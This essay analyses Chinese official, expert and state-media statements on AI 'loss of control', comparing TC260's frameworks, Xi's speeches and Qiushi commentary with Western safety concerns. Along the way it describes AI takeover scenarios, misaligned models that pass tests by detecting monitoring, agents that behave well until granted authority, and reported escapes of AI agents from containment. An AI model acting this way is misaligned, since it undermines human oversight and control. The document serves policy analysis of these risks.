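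Part of the disagreement is about the word "ideology", which can mean what Xi believes, the language officials must use, or a means of keeping the Party disciplined. The Wilson Center's *Xi Jinping and Ideology* advises policymakers to specify which they mean. It finds that Xi dislikes dogmatism but is preoccupied with conviction and dedication. Such a leader might insist that officials show faith in the Party, yet be flexible about what that faith requires. Ideology would then strongly influence how officials talk and behave towards their superiors, but perhaps have little influence on how many AI models the state licenses.

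Rudd's essay also dates from 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and his cases are mostly about politics, the economy and foreign policy. Marx didn't address whether a machine might deceive its operators, and an ideology that influences whether Xi favours state-owned firms needn't influence how he judges the chance of that happening.

### What a constant doctrine can still do

The timing test has a limit, because a constant factor can be necessary for an event without explaining its timing. Oxygen doesn't explain why a house burned down on Tuesday rather than Monday, but the house couldn't have burned without it. Similarly, ChatGPT or DeepSeek might explain when the leaders began to worry about AI, while the doctrine determined what they could say and would consider doing about it.

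When the leaders decided to discuss the dangers of AI, they did take their wording from the doctrine. They used "coordinating development and security", a phrase Xi had applied to other subjects for years, and chose familiar remedies such as monitoring, early warning and emergency response. WAICO's stated respect for national sovereignty might limit the choice of remedies further. An international limit on training the most powerful models would probably require giving inspectors the right to enter data centres in member countries, which a government that puts sovereignty first would find hard to propose. But sovereignty isn't a specifically Marxist concern, and many other governments would also refuse the inspectors.

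The doctrine may also keep people from stating certain conclusions. Over nine years, the leaders went from asking for "controllable" AI to warning about loss of control, but they did not say in any of the statements in the table that China should slow its own most advanced research. On 2 December 2026, the computer scientist Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, responded to the American calls for a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," he said, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). China was close to the frontier by then, and Gao had an international audience, so both the gap account and the diplomatic account would have predicted a more conciliatory answer.

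Yet Johnson said much the same in Washington. The doctrine may have supplied Gao's phrase without supplying his opinion.

The Chinese government's response to proposals for slowing AI development is also hard to attribute to doctrine. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require slower development. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan 2026) found that Chinese media reported these statements and that the government did not comment. Officials attacked the idea only in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, combined it with a call for tighter controls on chip exports to China. If Marxist doctrine were the reason for their opposition, officials would already have had grounds to object in June.

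But the government's silence that summer didn't amount to approval. Zhuang and Sheehan also report that some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed interest, in conversation, in slowing frontier AI development. These people evidently can see a slowdown as a remedy, though it's unclear whether they could recommend one in an official document. If they couldn't, the reason might be the doctrine, the quarrel with Washington or ordinary caution about their careers.

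### Where the three views disagree

If officials who talk about losing control mostly mean hackers, forbidden content and foreign suppliers, the view that the doctrine allows for catastrophic risk loses its best evidence. There is also less of a change for capability or diplomacy to explain.

The views also differ on who can voice the fear of losing control of AI, and how. If the doctrine stifles that fear, scientists should be able to express it more easily than officials, and no official should be able to conclude that China ought to slow down. If the doctrine has a place for the fear, officials of any rank should be able to raise it in the approved formulas. If ideology decides little, what people may say should change with China's foreign relations and its position in the AI race, even when the formulas stay the same.

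Actions are a harder test than statements because they require officials to give something up. If officials have absorbed the Party's teaching about worst cases, they should be testing dangerous models and restricting some of them, even if this slows growth. If they consider AI too important to fear, they would accept only precautions that cause no delay. If safety language is mainly for foreigners, there should be many speeches but few new obligations for Chinese companies. On Lu's account, however, real obligations will follow as Chinese models improve.

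People have also warned the Party before that progress would end in disaster, and the three views imply different accounts of how it responded. It may have silenced those people until the damage was obvious, or it may have fitted their warnings into its doctrine and acted early. Or it may have changed its policies when the harm became too great, and adjusted the theory afterwards.

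## What Chinese official texts mean by loss of control

Chinese speakers use *shikong*, the usual word for loss of control, about a skidding car, an angry crowd or a household budget. An official who applies it to AI could mean a machine that resists its operators, a delivery robot that runs into a pedestrian, or a chatbot that repeats banned opinions. Only the first meaning would show that the Party shares the fear of AI escaping human direction.

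Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) that Chinese literature had no established definition of loss of control for AI. Li, writing for CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, proposed that an AI system is out of control if it doesn't operate according to the goals people intended, or if people can't effectively supervise it and intervene.

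Li's definition is very broad because meeting either condition is enough. A translation program that keeps inserting insults is out of control, even though anyone can switch it off. So is a trading system that does exactly what its owner wants but acts too fast for anyone to interrupt. A system that pursues the wrong goal and that nobody can stop meets both conditions, and this is what people who fear an AI takeover have in mind.

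Li also thinks two tests from international law could apply to AI systems by analogy. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it supports the group and helps organise or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" of an act only if it gave direct orders for that act. An army that planned a drone swarm's mission might have overall control of the swarm without effective control of each strike. A leader who promises to keep AI under human control could mean either kind of control.

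"Controllable" (*kekong*) contains the same character for control and is no more precise. One way to interpret both words is to ask what might escape, and from whose control. When officials want "autonomously controllable" chips, they fear that a foreign government could cut off the supply. When a regulator wants controllable chatbots, the fear is often that political content will escape the Party's control. A cybersecurity specialist worries that a hacker will take over a power station's AI from its operator. Arcesati mentions all three meanings in DigiChina, and none of them involves an AI acting for itself.

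In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and named two, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne. He probably meant attackers using such models, not models escaping from their developers, but a reader could easily confuse the two.

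### The last of 26 risks

The first detailed official description of AI escaping everyone's control appeared in September 2024 in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and remedies. TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity and works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The framework describes a future AI that acquires outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries "to seize control from humans".

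This passage can't be about censorship, because a chatbot can say something forbidden about Taiwan without copying itself or acquiring resources. It isn't about foreign suppliers or hackers either. The drafters also did not accept as certain the Marxist argument that machines cannot have purposes of their own.

It is much less prominent in the catalogue, where the drafters put it last of 26 risks, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes in traditional views on employment, fertility and education. The other risks include threats to "ideological security" and the danger that "certain countries" would cut off China's supply of chips. The drafters also used "loss of control" in an everyday sense, for AI in finance, energy or transport that fails because of improper use or an outside attack.

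The drafters proposed little that would help against a power-seeking AI. They listed technical countermeasures for each group of risks, but only two for the ethical risks: developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and AI in key sectors should have efficient emergency controls. Emergency controls in a hospital wouldn't help much if its AI had already copied itself to a server abroad.

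In a different chapter, TC260 proposed a more useful measure, under which the authorities would register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold and require safety protection from design to maintenance. The threshold would cover powerful systems whatever their use, but TC260 justified the measure as part of a general scheme for managing AI and did not connect it with the takeover scenario.

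### A sudden leap in intelligence

TC260 released a second version of its framework on 15 September 2025. Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that the preface described the past year's breakthroughs in AI as "beyond expectation". In the revised takeover scenario, AI might likewise go through a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" (*yueqian*) in intelligence, and then acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control.

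The Chinese passage, which Tsinghua CISS reprints beside the English, begins with *bu paichu*, "it cannot be ruled out", so it describes a possibility to plan for rather than a forecast. The word "sudden" still matters for policy, because a single leap might come without the small early accidents that trigger-based regulation depends on.

The second version also moved loss of control from the end of a list of risks to the principles meant to guide the whole document. Under the new principle, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (*kexin yingyong, fangfan shikong*), the document calls for strict prevention of loss-of-control risks that could "threaten the survival and development of humanity". The Chinese wording is as strong as the English and comes very close to the definition of existential risk.

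The new principle came with more specific remedies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix that begins with human control, under which people should keep the final decision at critical stages. The drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They also want developers to test their models regularly for signs that loss of control is possible.

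Another addition is a scheme for grading AI risks by a system's level of intelligence, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. Grading by intelligence would be of little use for censorship, since a weak model can produce a banned slogan as easily as a powerful one. It makes more sense if the drafters think capability is dangerous in itself.

Even here, *shikong* has more than one meaning. Among the real-world risks, the drafters list "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. They mean that a model could learn this knowledge in training and pass it on to terrorists, bypassing the existing system for preventing the spread of weapons. This could happen even if the AI is perfectly obedient, so counting every use of *shikong* as a warning about disobedient AI would exaggerate how much the drafters say about that risk.

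The Chinese heading for the takeover scenario refers to the "awakening" of self-awareness, which seems to imply that an AI must become conscious before it wants power. Researchers who worry about misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, don't usually think consciousness is necessary. Laboratories can still test for the other items on the list, such as self-replication, without deciding whether the AI is conscious.

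### What the experts added

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the Framework's second version changed the aim from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Jiang quotes him calling this a "major leap". Wang says the Framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

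Wang put humanity third in that list, perhaps out of habit. But he distinguished the new material from the familiar subjects of "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation", meaning propaganda and influence operations. This suggests he didn't think loss of control was just another name for harmful content.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote even more directly that the new version had brought "existential risks" into policy. His examples were people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI developing uncontrollable behaviour. Sheehan and Singer, who quote him, treat such explanations as useful but imperfect guides to what regulators will do. Both Wang and Hong are experts, not officials, so the CAC can publicise their views without committing itself to them. The Framework itself is not binding either. The announcement of the second version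 calls it a "technical document" of the committee, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

The drafters seem to have been writing mainly for Chinese readers. Sheehan and Singer note that each version came with an official English translation, and that TC260 presented the first as a way of carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. But China released the second during its annual cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, where it instead promoted cooperation on spreading AI through the economy. So foreign policy doesn't easily explain why the drafters made the warning stronger.

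### What Xi said to the Politburo and the scientists

The Framework has far less authority than a speech by Xi, but it is much more specific. On 30 January 2026, Xi spoke to the Politburo about "future industries". According to the state news agency's summary, in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), he told officials to guard against "related risks". *Qiushi* printed the speech about four months later. In the full Chinese text, Xi wants officials to anticipate "new types of risk" such as technology getting out of control (*jishu shikong*), breaches of ethics and misuse of data.

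Either the agency left the phrase out of its summary or someone added it before publication, and outsiders can't tell which. Anyone who relied on the summary would have concluded that Xi didn't mention loss of control, which is wrong if the printed text matches what he said.

The phrase *jishu shikong* doesn't refer to AI in particular. In *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, Xi (2026) listed the main fields as quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence and sixth-generation mobile networks. The list includes AI, since embodied intelligence means AI in robots and other machines, but the phrase could equally cover a modified microbe that escapes from a factory. Xi used it in the last of his five points, where he also called for regulation that leaves industry room to grow. His use of the phrase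 is weak evidence that he feared losing control of AI, but it does show that the phrase was acceptable in a speech to the Politburo.

On 8 July, Xi told about 4,300 scientists and officials in Beijing that frontier technologies "such as AI" were developing faster and that their "double-edged sword" effect was increasingly apparent. He said this in the last of six points, after five on matters such as research funding and young scientists. Hubei Daily (2026) printed both the full speech and the state news agency's summary, which omits the remark.

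Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) called this a "rhetorical escalation" from AI that might go wrong to AI that is going wrong. Xi's wording supports this reading, since he described an effect people could already see. For the same reason, he probably wasn't talking about a future AI takeover, and he did not use the word *shikong*. The remedies he listed were ethical standards for AI and the life sciences, better monitoring and emergency response, and stronger protection for key sites and facilities. These would also suit fraud, unsafe experiments or sabotage.

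### The Shanghai speech in two languages

Xi did use the term about AI nine days later, in Shanghai. The official English translation is mostly accurate but does not convey several features of the Chinese text.

The most important difference between the English and Chinese texts is in the sentence about loss of control. In Xi's English text, AI is advancing "at a staggering speed" and governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese sentence uses the form "the more ... the more" to say that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve the measures that prevent loss of control. Xi was saying that progress in AI makes precautions more urgent, but not that the progress should slow down.

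In an earlier passage about governments strengthening *anquan dixian*, the "bottom line" of safety or security, the translators wrote "the line of security". *Dixian* is also the word in Xi's "bottom-line thinking", the method of preparing for the worst outcome. A Chinese official would recognise the connection, but a reader of the English could not. The translators also shortened the question "When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them?" to one about "thinking machines".

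The speech shares some wording with the second version of the Framework. Xi called for AI to be a "trusted tool" (*kexin gongju*), and the Framework's new principle pairs the same word, *kexin* ("trustworthy"), with "preventing loss of control" (*fangfan shikong*). The clause about keeping AI always under human control is identical in the two Chinese texts. Xi's speechwriters need not have taken that clause from TC260, since the Global AI Governance Initiative has a similar one, but together the matches suggest that they knew the specialists' vocabulary.

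If so, they knew what the drafters meant by preventing loss of control, and they left out the reference to human survival. Perhaps they thought it too alarming for an opening ceremony, or Xi may not share that fear. The remaining text warns that AI could escape the control of *renlei*, humankind, not of the Party or the state, and political censorship is a poor explanation of that wording.

Xi said he wanted AI to be a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and to run "both fast and steadily". The image comes from a passage on giving equal weight to development and security, and neither the image nor that principle gives guidance on when to slow AI development.

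The safety passage also has a diplomatic purpose. Right after citing security as a reason for all countries to keep AI under human control, Xi urged them to oppose "overstretching" the concept of national security in AI. Chinese officials usually make this complaint about American export controls.

### Handing judgement to algorithms

Two days before the speech, *Qiushi* published an essay that describes losing control quite differently, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain humanity's tool"). Wen Ping (2026), a pen name used for commentary, asks whether people will give up independent judgement and submit to the output of algorithms as AI's predictions improve.

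This scenario does not require anyone to build a power-seeking AI. People start to describe their own growth in terms of "parameters" and see others as "user profiles". They let AI decide who receives information, resources and opportunities, although the public can neither understand nor question how it works. People become "data nodes", and society turns into a giant testing ground for algorithms. Wen Ping calls this the dissolution of human subjectivity (*zhutixing*), meaning people's standing as those who judge and act.

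The essay makes the conventional Marxist argument that a machine is an objectification of human powers, and that people shouldn't let it become an alien force that dominates them. Wen Ping blames Western "instrumental rationalism", which values efficiency above all, for the habit of revering algorithms, and looks to the Chinese classics for a remedy. Confucius taught that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning that a person shouldn't be limited to one use, as a pot is. Wen Ping still takes the danger seriously despite the argument that AI is a tool, and insists that such worries are unlike the groundless fear of the man of Qi, who in a Chinese fable worried that the sky would fall.

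Wen Ping proposes laws on data, algorithmic decisions and model evaluation; ethics reviews from research to use; accountability for companies; and public education about AI. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, prints a machine translation beside the Chinese. The translation is reliable on these points, but its main difficulty is again *anquan*. When Wen Ping quotes Xi's speech of 8 July, the translation has "safe and controllable" for *anquan kekong*, whereas the official translators of the Shanghai speech chose "secure and controllable" for the same four characters.

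The table sets the texts side by side. "Humanity's" in the third column means that the text itself refers to humans or humankind.

| Date | Issuer | What escapes whose control | Remedy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | TC260 | Future AI escapes humanity's | Emergency controls in key sectors | Non-binding technical framework |
| September 2025 | TC260 | Future AI escapes humanity's; weapons knowledge escapes governments' | Final human decision, circuit breakers, regular tests | Non-binding technical framework |
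| Autumn 2025 | Wang Yingchun and Hong Yanqing | AI escapes humanity's | Human control, value alignment | Expert commentary |
| 30 January 2026 | Xi | "Technology" in new industries; whose control is unstated | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Politburo speech, later in *Qiushi* |
| 8 July 2026 | Xi | Nothing specified; AI brings visible harm as well as benefit | Ethical standards, monitoring, protection of key sites | Speech to a national science conference |
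| 15 July 2026 | Wen Ping | Decisions escape ordinary people's | Laws, ethics review, company accountability, education | Commentary in *Qiushi* |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi | AI escapes humanity's | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Public speech by the top leader |

### Is it the same fear?

Analysts disagree about how closely these texts match foreign concerns about AI safety. Sheehan thinks Chinese policymakers have begun to use the ambiguous word *anquan* to cover severe risks from AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went much further and wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us".

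Alex Colville objected to this in a 2025 article for the China Media Project. He argued that Chinese regulators put the Party's political security first when they speak of AI *anquan*, and that foreigners mistake this for agreement because the translation is familiar. His main example is a December 2024 pledge by Chinese AI companies to test their models for safety. Singer had described it as evidence of a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards.

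Colville compared the pledge with standards that the CAC released three months later. The standards require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions every month. The tests cover 31 main risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. According to one set of sample questions, a model should treat advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had helped with the standards, so Colville thinks the standards are a fair guide to what the signatories meant by safety.

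He also asked three approved Chinese chatbots, in English, for exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture, a request that a foreign safety researcher wouldn't consider dangerous. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave no programmes and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model suggested some, along with government-sponsored ones and a reminder about national unity.

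This is good evidence of what companies must do before they can release a chatbot. It doesn't show what TC260 meant by an AI that copies itself and seeks power, and Colville doesn't discuss that passage. Chinese officials could be sincere in both the standards and the Framework, since a government may want its chatbots to deny that Taiwan has democratised and also want AI to remain under human control.

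Sheehan and Singer concede much of Colville's case. They write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules and that this is unlikely to change. But they add that a list that used to contain mostly political and commercial risks now also includes catastrophic ones. Clark's sentence fails because it does not distinguish which risks come first, the subject of Colville's evidence, from which risks are on the list at all, the subject of Sheehan and Singer's.

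The Party's interest in power doesn't make its fear of runaway AI less genuine. Sheehan and Singer describe it as a fear of AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". But human control and Party control are not equivalent. An AI that obeyed the Party perfectly could satisfy every official demand for control and still help a government manipulate what its citizens believe. Colville cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who counts such manipulation among the catastrophic risks of AI.

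The term "value alignment", which appears in the Framework's new principle, is similarly ambiguous. A Chinese regulator may agree with foreign researchers about the technique but want to align AI with core socialist values. In Shanghai, Xi called for "humanity's common values" to shape the values of AI, but he did so while discussing respect between civilizations, not safety. An agreement to align AI could therefore hide a serious disagreement about which values to align it with.

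### Do the leaders mean misalignment?

Arcesati raises a narrower doubt in DigiChina. She accepts that Xi was probably warning about AI systems that misbehave, but finds it unclear from his speech and other signals whether Chinese leaders worry about misalignment as foreign safety researchers understand it. The leaders might only fear that complex systems will behave unpredictably, as any complicated machine can.

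She suggests that one clue is Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks. Inherent risks (*neisheng*) come from the technology itself, so he may have meant flaws in the way developers design their models. The second version of the Framework complicates this clue. It lists problems such as unexplainable AI under inherent risks, but it puts the scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and competes with humanity under derivative risks, along with unemployment and the strain on electricity supplies.

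"Derivative" is also a better translation of Xi's other word, *yansheng*, than "secondary", which makes the risks sound less important. If his speechwriters were following the Framework's categories, the takeover scenario would fall in the half of his phrase that Arcesati doesn't rely on. But they may not have followed the categories that closely, since "inherent and derivative" is also a natural way to say "all kinds of". Either way, the phrase is weak evidence that Xi has misalignment in mind.

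Xi's remedies don't make clear what he meant by loss of control. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response would suit an AI that breaks down, because a breakdown is usually visible. They would work less well against a misaligned system that behaves differently when it detects monitoring, a possibility Xi did not mention. TC260's regular tests for loss of control come closer to addressing it, but a misaligned model that can detect a test could still pass.

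Arcesati is right that Xi's words don't show a belief in misalignment, but his warning can be real without one. A minister may worry about a nuclear meltdown and leave the physics to engineers. The second Framework is the only one of these official texts that both clearly describes AI competing with humanity for control and treats loss of control as a threat to human survival. In his Shanghai speech, Xi raised the possibility that AI might escape control, but he did not endorse any particular account of how it would happen or how bad it would be.

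There are now also real examples of *shikong* that are neither political nor apocalyptic. AsiaOne reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a containment barrier during tests at the UK AI Security Institute. An official who now speaks of AI getting out of control could mean incidents like these.

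Arcesati reads the *Qiushi* essay as a sign that the Party may be moving towards a wider idea of human control that includes people's judgement and power as well as their ability to stop a machine. Wen Ping's concern is real, but it would lead to different policies from a fear of AI takeover. Limiting the training of the most powerful models would do little to prevent people from deferring to the algorithms they already use. The State Council's plan to have smart devices and AI agents in use almost everywhere by 2030 would make that deference more likely. A government that worried only about deference could teach schoolchildren to question algorithms while still letting its laboratories train ever larger models.

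## Who in China can voice the fear, and in what words

Two Chinese speakers warned the UN Security Council about AI on 18 July 2023. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences spoke of "the risk of AI replacing and causing the extinction of humankind". Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, wanted to keep AI from "turning into a runaway wild horse" and said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Both men described people losing control of AI, but only Zeng, who didn't represent the government, mentioned extinction. MIRI quotes both speeches.

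Scientists and officials have mostly kept to this division since then, although by late 2026 the Party's theoretical journal had printed a warning about human survival. A public call for China itself to stop is much harder to find.

### What scientists say at home and abroad

Zeng is the most outspoken of the scientists. In 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction risk published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. In a March 2024 interview he said that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would see people "as humans see ants". On a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

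State newspapers seem comfortable publishing Zeng. The *Global Times* printed his UN speech in English the day after he gave it. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's own newspaper, published a conversation in Chinese between Zeng and its commentator Peng Fei about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. The paper's editors evidently thought the subject suitable for their readers and Zeng a suitable person to explain it.

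Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) in China, began mentioning AI safety in public talks around 2020. In October 2023 he and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council, published a paper in English with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other foreign colleagues. Sheehan quotes their warning that unchecked AI could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They wanted large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, over three times the share that Zhang Yaqin proposed in Beijing five months later. Yao and Zhang were senior advisers on the international report on AI safety that the British government commissioned. In June 2025, Yao said that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough, and called for attention to "existential risks".

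The blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* offers good evidence that Chinese scientists don't talk about extinction mainly to please foreigners, despite what these examples could suggest. It collects remarks by three scientists, most made in Chinese and many at events with only Chinese people in the audience. Scientists trying to deceive foreigners would be unlikely to use a language most foreigners can't read. But the post also suggests that some experts may raise the subject to be seen as among the world's farsighted technologists.

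One of the three, Huang Tiejun, chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In 2021 he and the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote a paper with five others on the dangers of general AI. They argued that if an AI improves itself until it far surpasses people, and there are not enough countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". This was not a fringe opinion, since Gao had led the Politburo's 2018 study session on AI.

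Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, told a Chinese internet conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but that "we have already lost control" of much cruder systems. He meant that neural networks are hard to control, not that machines were taking over. But he has also said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines "should be restricted and regulated".

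The third scientist is Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, he called for research to shift urgently towards safety. He has proposed an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should improve equally, so that a line plotting one against the other rises at 45 degrees. This is more demanding than the Party's formula about development and security, because a laboratory that fell below the line would have to improve its safety or hold back its capabilities. But nobody has a common unit for measuring the two, so a laboratory could easily claim to be on the line.

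### How scholars' ideas reach the leadership

Sheehan thinks Chinese academics have more influence on policy than their American counterparts. Company executives often dominate the debate in Washington, but Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to do so. Chinese academics sit on government advisory bodies, and officials consult them when drafting policy. In his 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan also described several think tanks and scholars who contribute ideas to rule-making at the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Science and Technology.

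Xue chaired the advisory committee whose 2021 call for human control reappeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The similar wording suggests that the idea came from specialists, but it doesn't show that the leaders accepted their reasons. In the same month as the Initiative, Xue put his name to an English-language paper that warned of extinction, while the Initiative called only for human control.

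Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, later set up an institution to promote these ideas, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It started in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris and describes itself as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it was a network of existing bodies, centred on Tsinghua, and that it mainly represented China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it showed few signs of testing advanced models itself, although some of its members test them. Its leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but couldn't establish the exact relationship.

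The Association's English name puts safety before development. Its Chinese name, which means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", puts development first, as does the Party's phrase "coordinating development and security". That phrase is probably why the name includes "development". The membership of the China Center for Information Industry Development also fits this explanation. The center belongs to the industry ministry and has little connection with AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to balance the safety specialists.

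Singer and colleagues call the Association a significant victory for people who had long warned about catastrophic risks, and think it may have influenced Xi's April 2025 speech to the Politburo. But they think the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. If so, the scholars succeeded partly because their concerns were useful to diplomats, and they might lose some of the government's support if other governments lost interest in AI safety.

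### Officials talk about control

Serving officials can sound alarmed without mentioning extinction. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", the kind of obvious danger Xi had warned officials about in 2019. Ding hoped AI would be Ali Baba's treasure cave and not Pandora's box.

Two men who are close to the government but not serving ministers gave more detailed warnings in March 2026. Both spoke to Chinese newspapers, and China Daily, a state newspaper for foreign readers, printed excerpts in English with a note that the views were not necessarily its own. In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering worries that AI agents may learn false information, act without human approval or be taken over by hackers. He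 would let them do simple tasks first, extend their permissions as they earned trust, and keep a record of everything they did. These are sensible precautions against ordinary failures, but an agent could pass his gradual test by behaving well only until it had enough authority.

In China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026), Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, describes AI developing from assistants to agents, then to humanoid machines and eventually to superintelligence. He says that without constraints, AI could surpass human capabilities. He asks whether humanity "needs or desires" this, and answers that AI should not go beyond "the boundaries of a tool".

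Li's advice makes sense only if AI could become something other than a tool, which the academic Marxists say is impossible. He also questions whether people should build superintelligence, which is further than the serving officials quoted here have gone. But he does not mention extinction in the excerpts, and he recommends "agile governance" and international cooperation without asking any Chinese laboratory to stop.

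### The state security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is more powerful and has different fears. On 13 September 2026 he published an article in the CAC's journal. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), he listed six major risks from AI. The first was that "hostile forces" would use it to produce political rumours cheaply and in large quantities, threatening China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security".

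Cyberattacks were second on Chen's list, and there he named American models. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber showed how much easier it was becoming to find and exploit weaknesses in software, but he did not accuse anyone of using them against China. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) gives the rest of his list: foreign intelligence agencies using AI to gather secrets, careless Chinese users typing sensitive information into foreign chatbots, some countries restricting China's access to technology, AI developing faster than the law, and AI changing warfare.

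Most of these dangers come from people, many of them foreigners. Catherine Thorbecke points out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Chen doesn't mention human extinction. She concludes that Beijing's more immediate nightmare is people using AI to tear society apart.

His list is good evidence of his ministry's priorities but weaker evidence of his beliefs about AI. The ministry runs China's intelligence service and secret police, so one would expect its head to write about spies and subversives. The CAC, which published his article, also guides TC260, the committee that warned in 2025 of a threat to human survival, so Chinese regulators can evidently worry about both kinds of threat.

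Chen was also careful to praise AI before warning about it. Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates the opening, where Chen sets out eight points from Xi's statements. The first is that China must treat AI as a strategic industry, and the second makes innovation the "primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". A junior official would be unwise to leave out development when even the minister of state security starts with it.

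### What Party media print

Three days before Chen's article, Guangming Online, the website of a Party newspaper, carried a Chinese-language Global Times report about three Anthropic researchers. They had warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The headline called this a "doomsday warning", but the passage in Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) reports their concerns without ridicule.

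Officials reacted differently to the essay of 12 September in which Anthropic's chief executive proposed both a slowdown in AI and tighter chip controls. Qi reports that within two days Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, had condemned "fear-mongering". The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War script". Zhuang and Sheehan found that these attacks were overwhelmingly about how Americans talk about China and said little about slowing AI. The comparison is imperfect, because a newspaper report and a ministry statement are different kinds of text, but Chinese readers had already seen the extinction warning on a Party website, and officials objected when an American attached demands about China to a similar warning.

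Even then, state media did not deny the danger. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Global Times, 14 September), Chen Qingrui (2026) asked whether declaring a winner in the AI race would make shared risks "any less real", and answered that it clearly would not.

In November, *Qiushi* printed its most explicit warning so far, that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Some Chinese readers take the key term, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as an "intelligence burst". The essay doesn't call for slowing AI development, and some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

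The timing may have been chosen for diplomatic reasons, since Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen a few days later and Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. But Party officials read *Qiushi* for doctrine, so it would be an odd place to address Americans. The fact that the journal printed this fear is strong evidence that Party doctrine does not rule out voicing it.

| Date | Speaker or publication | Language and audience | How far the warning goes |
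|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and colleagues | Chinese; specialists | Catastrophe without countermeasures |
| July 2023 | Zeng Yi | English; UN Security Council | Human extinction |
| October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and foreign colleagues | English; scientists and policymakers | Human extinction |
| March 2026 | Wu Hequan | Chinese newspaper, then English excerpts | Agents acting without approval |
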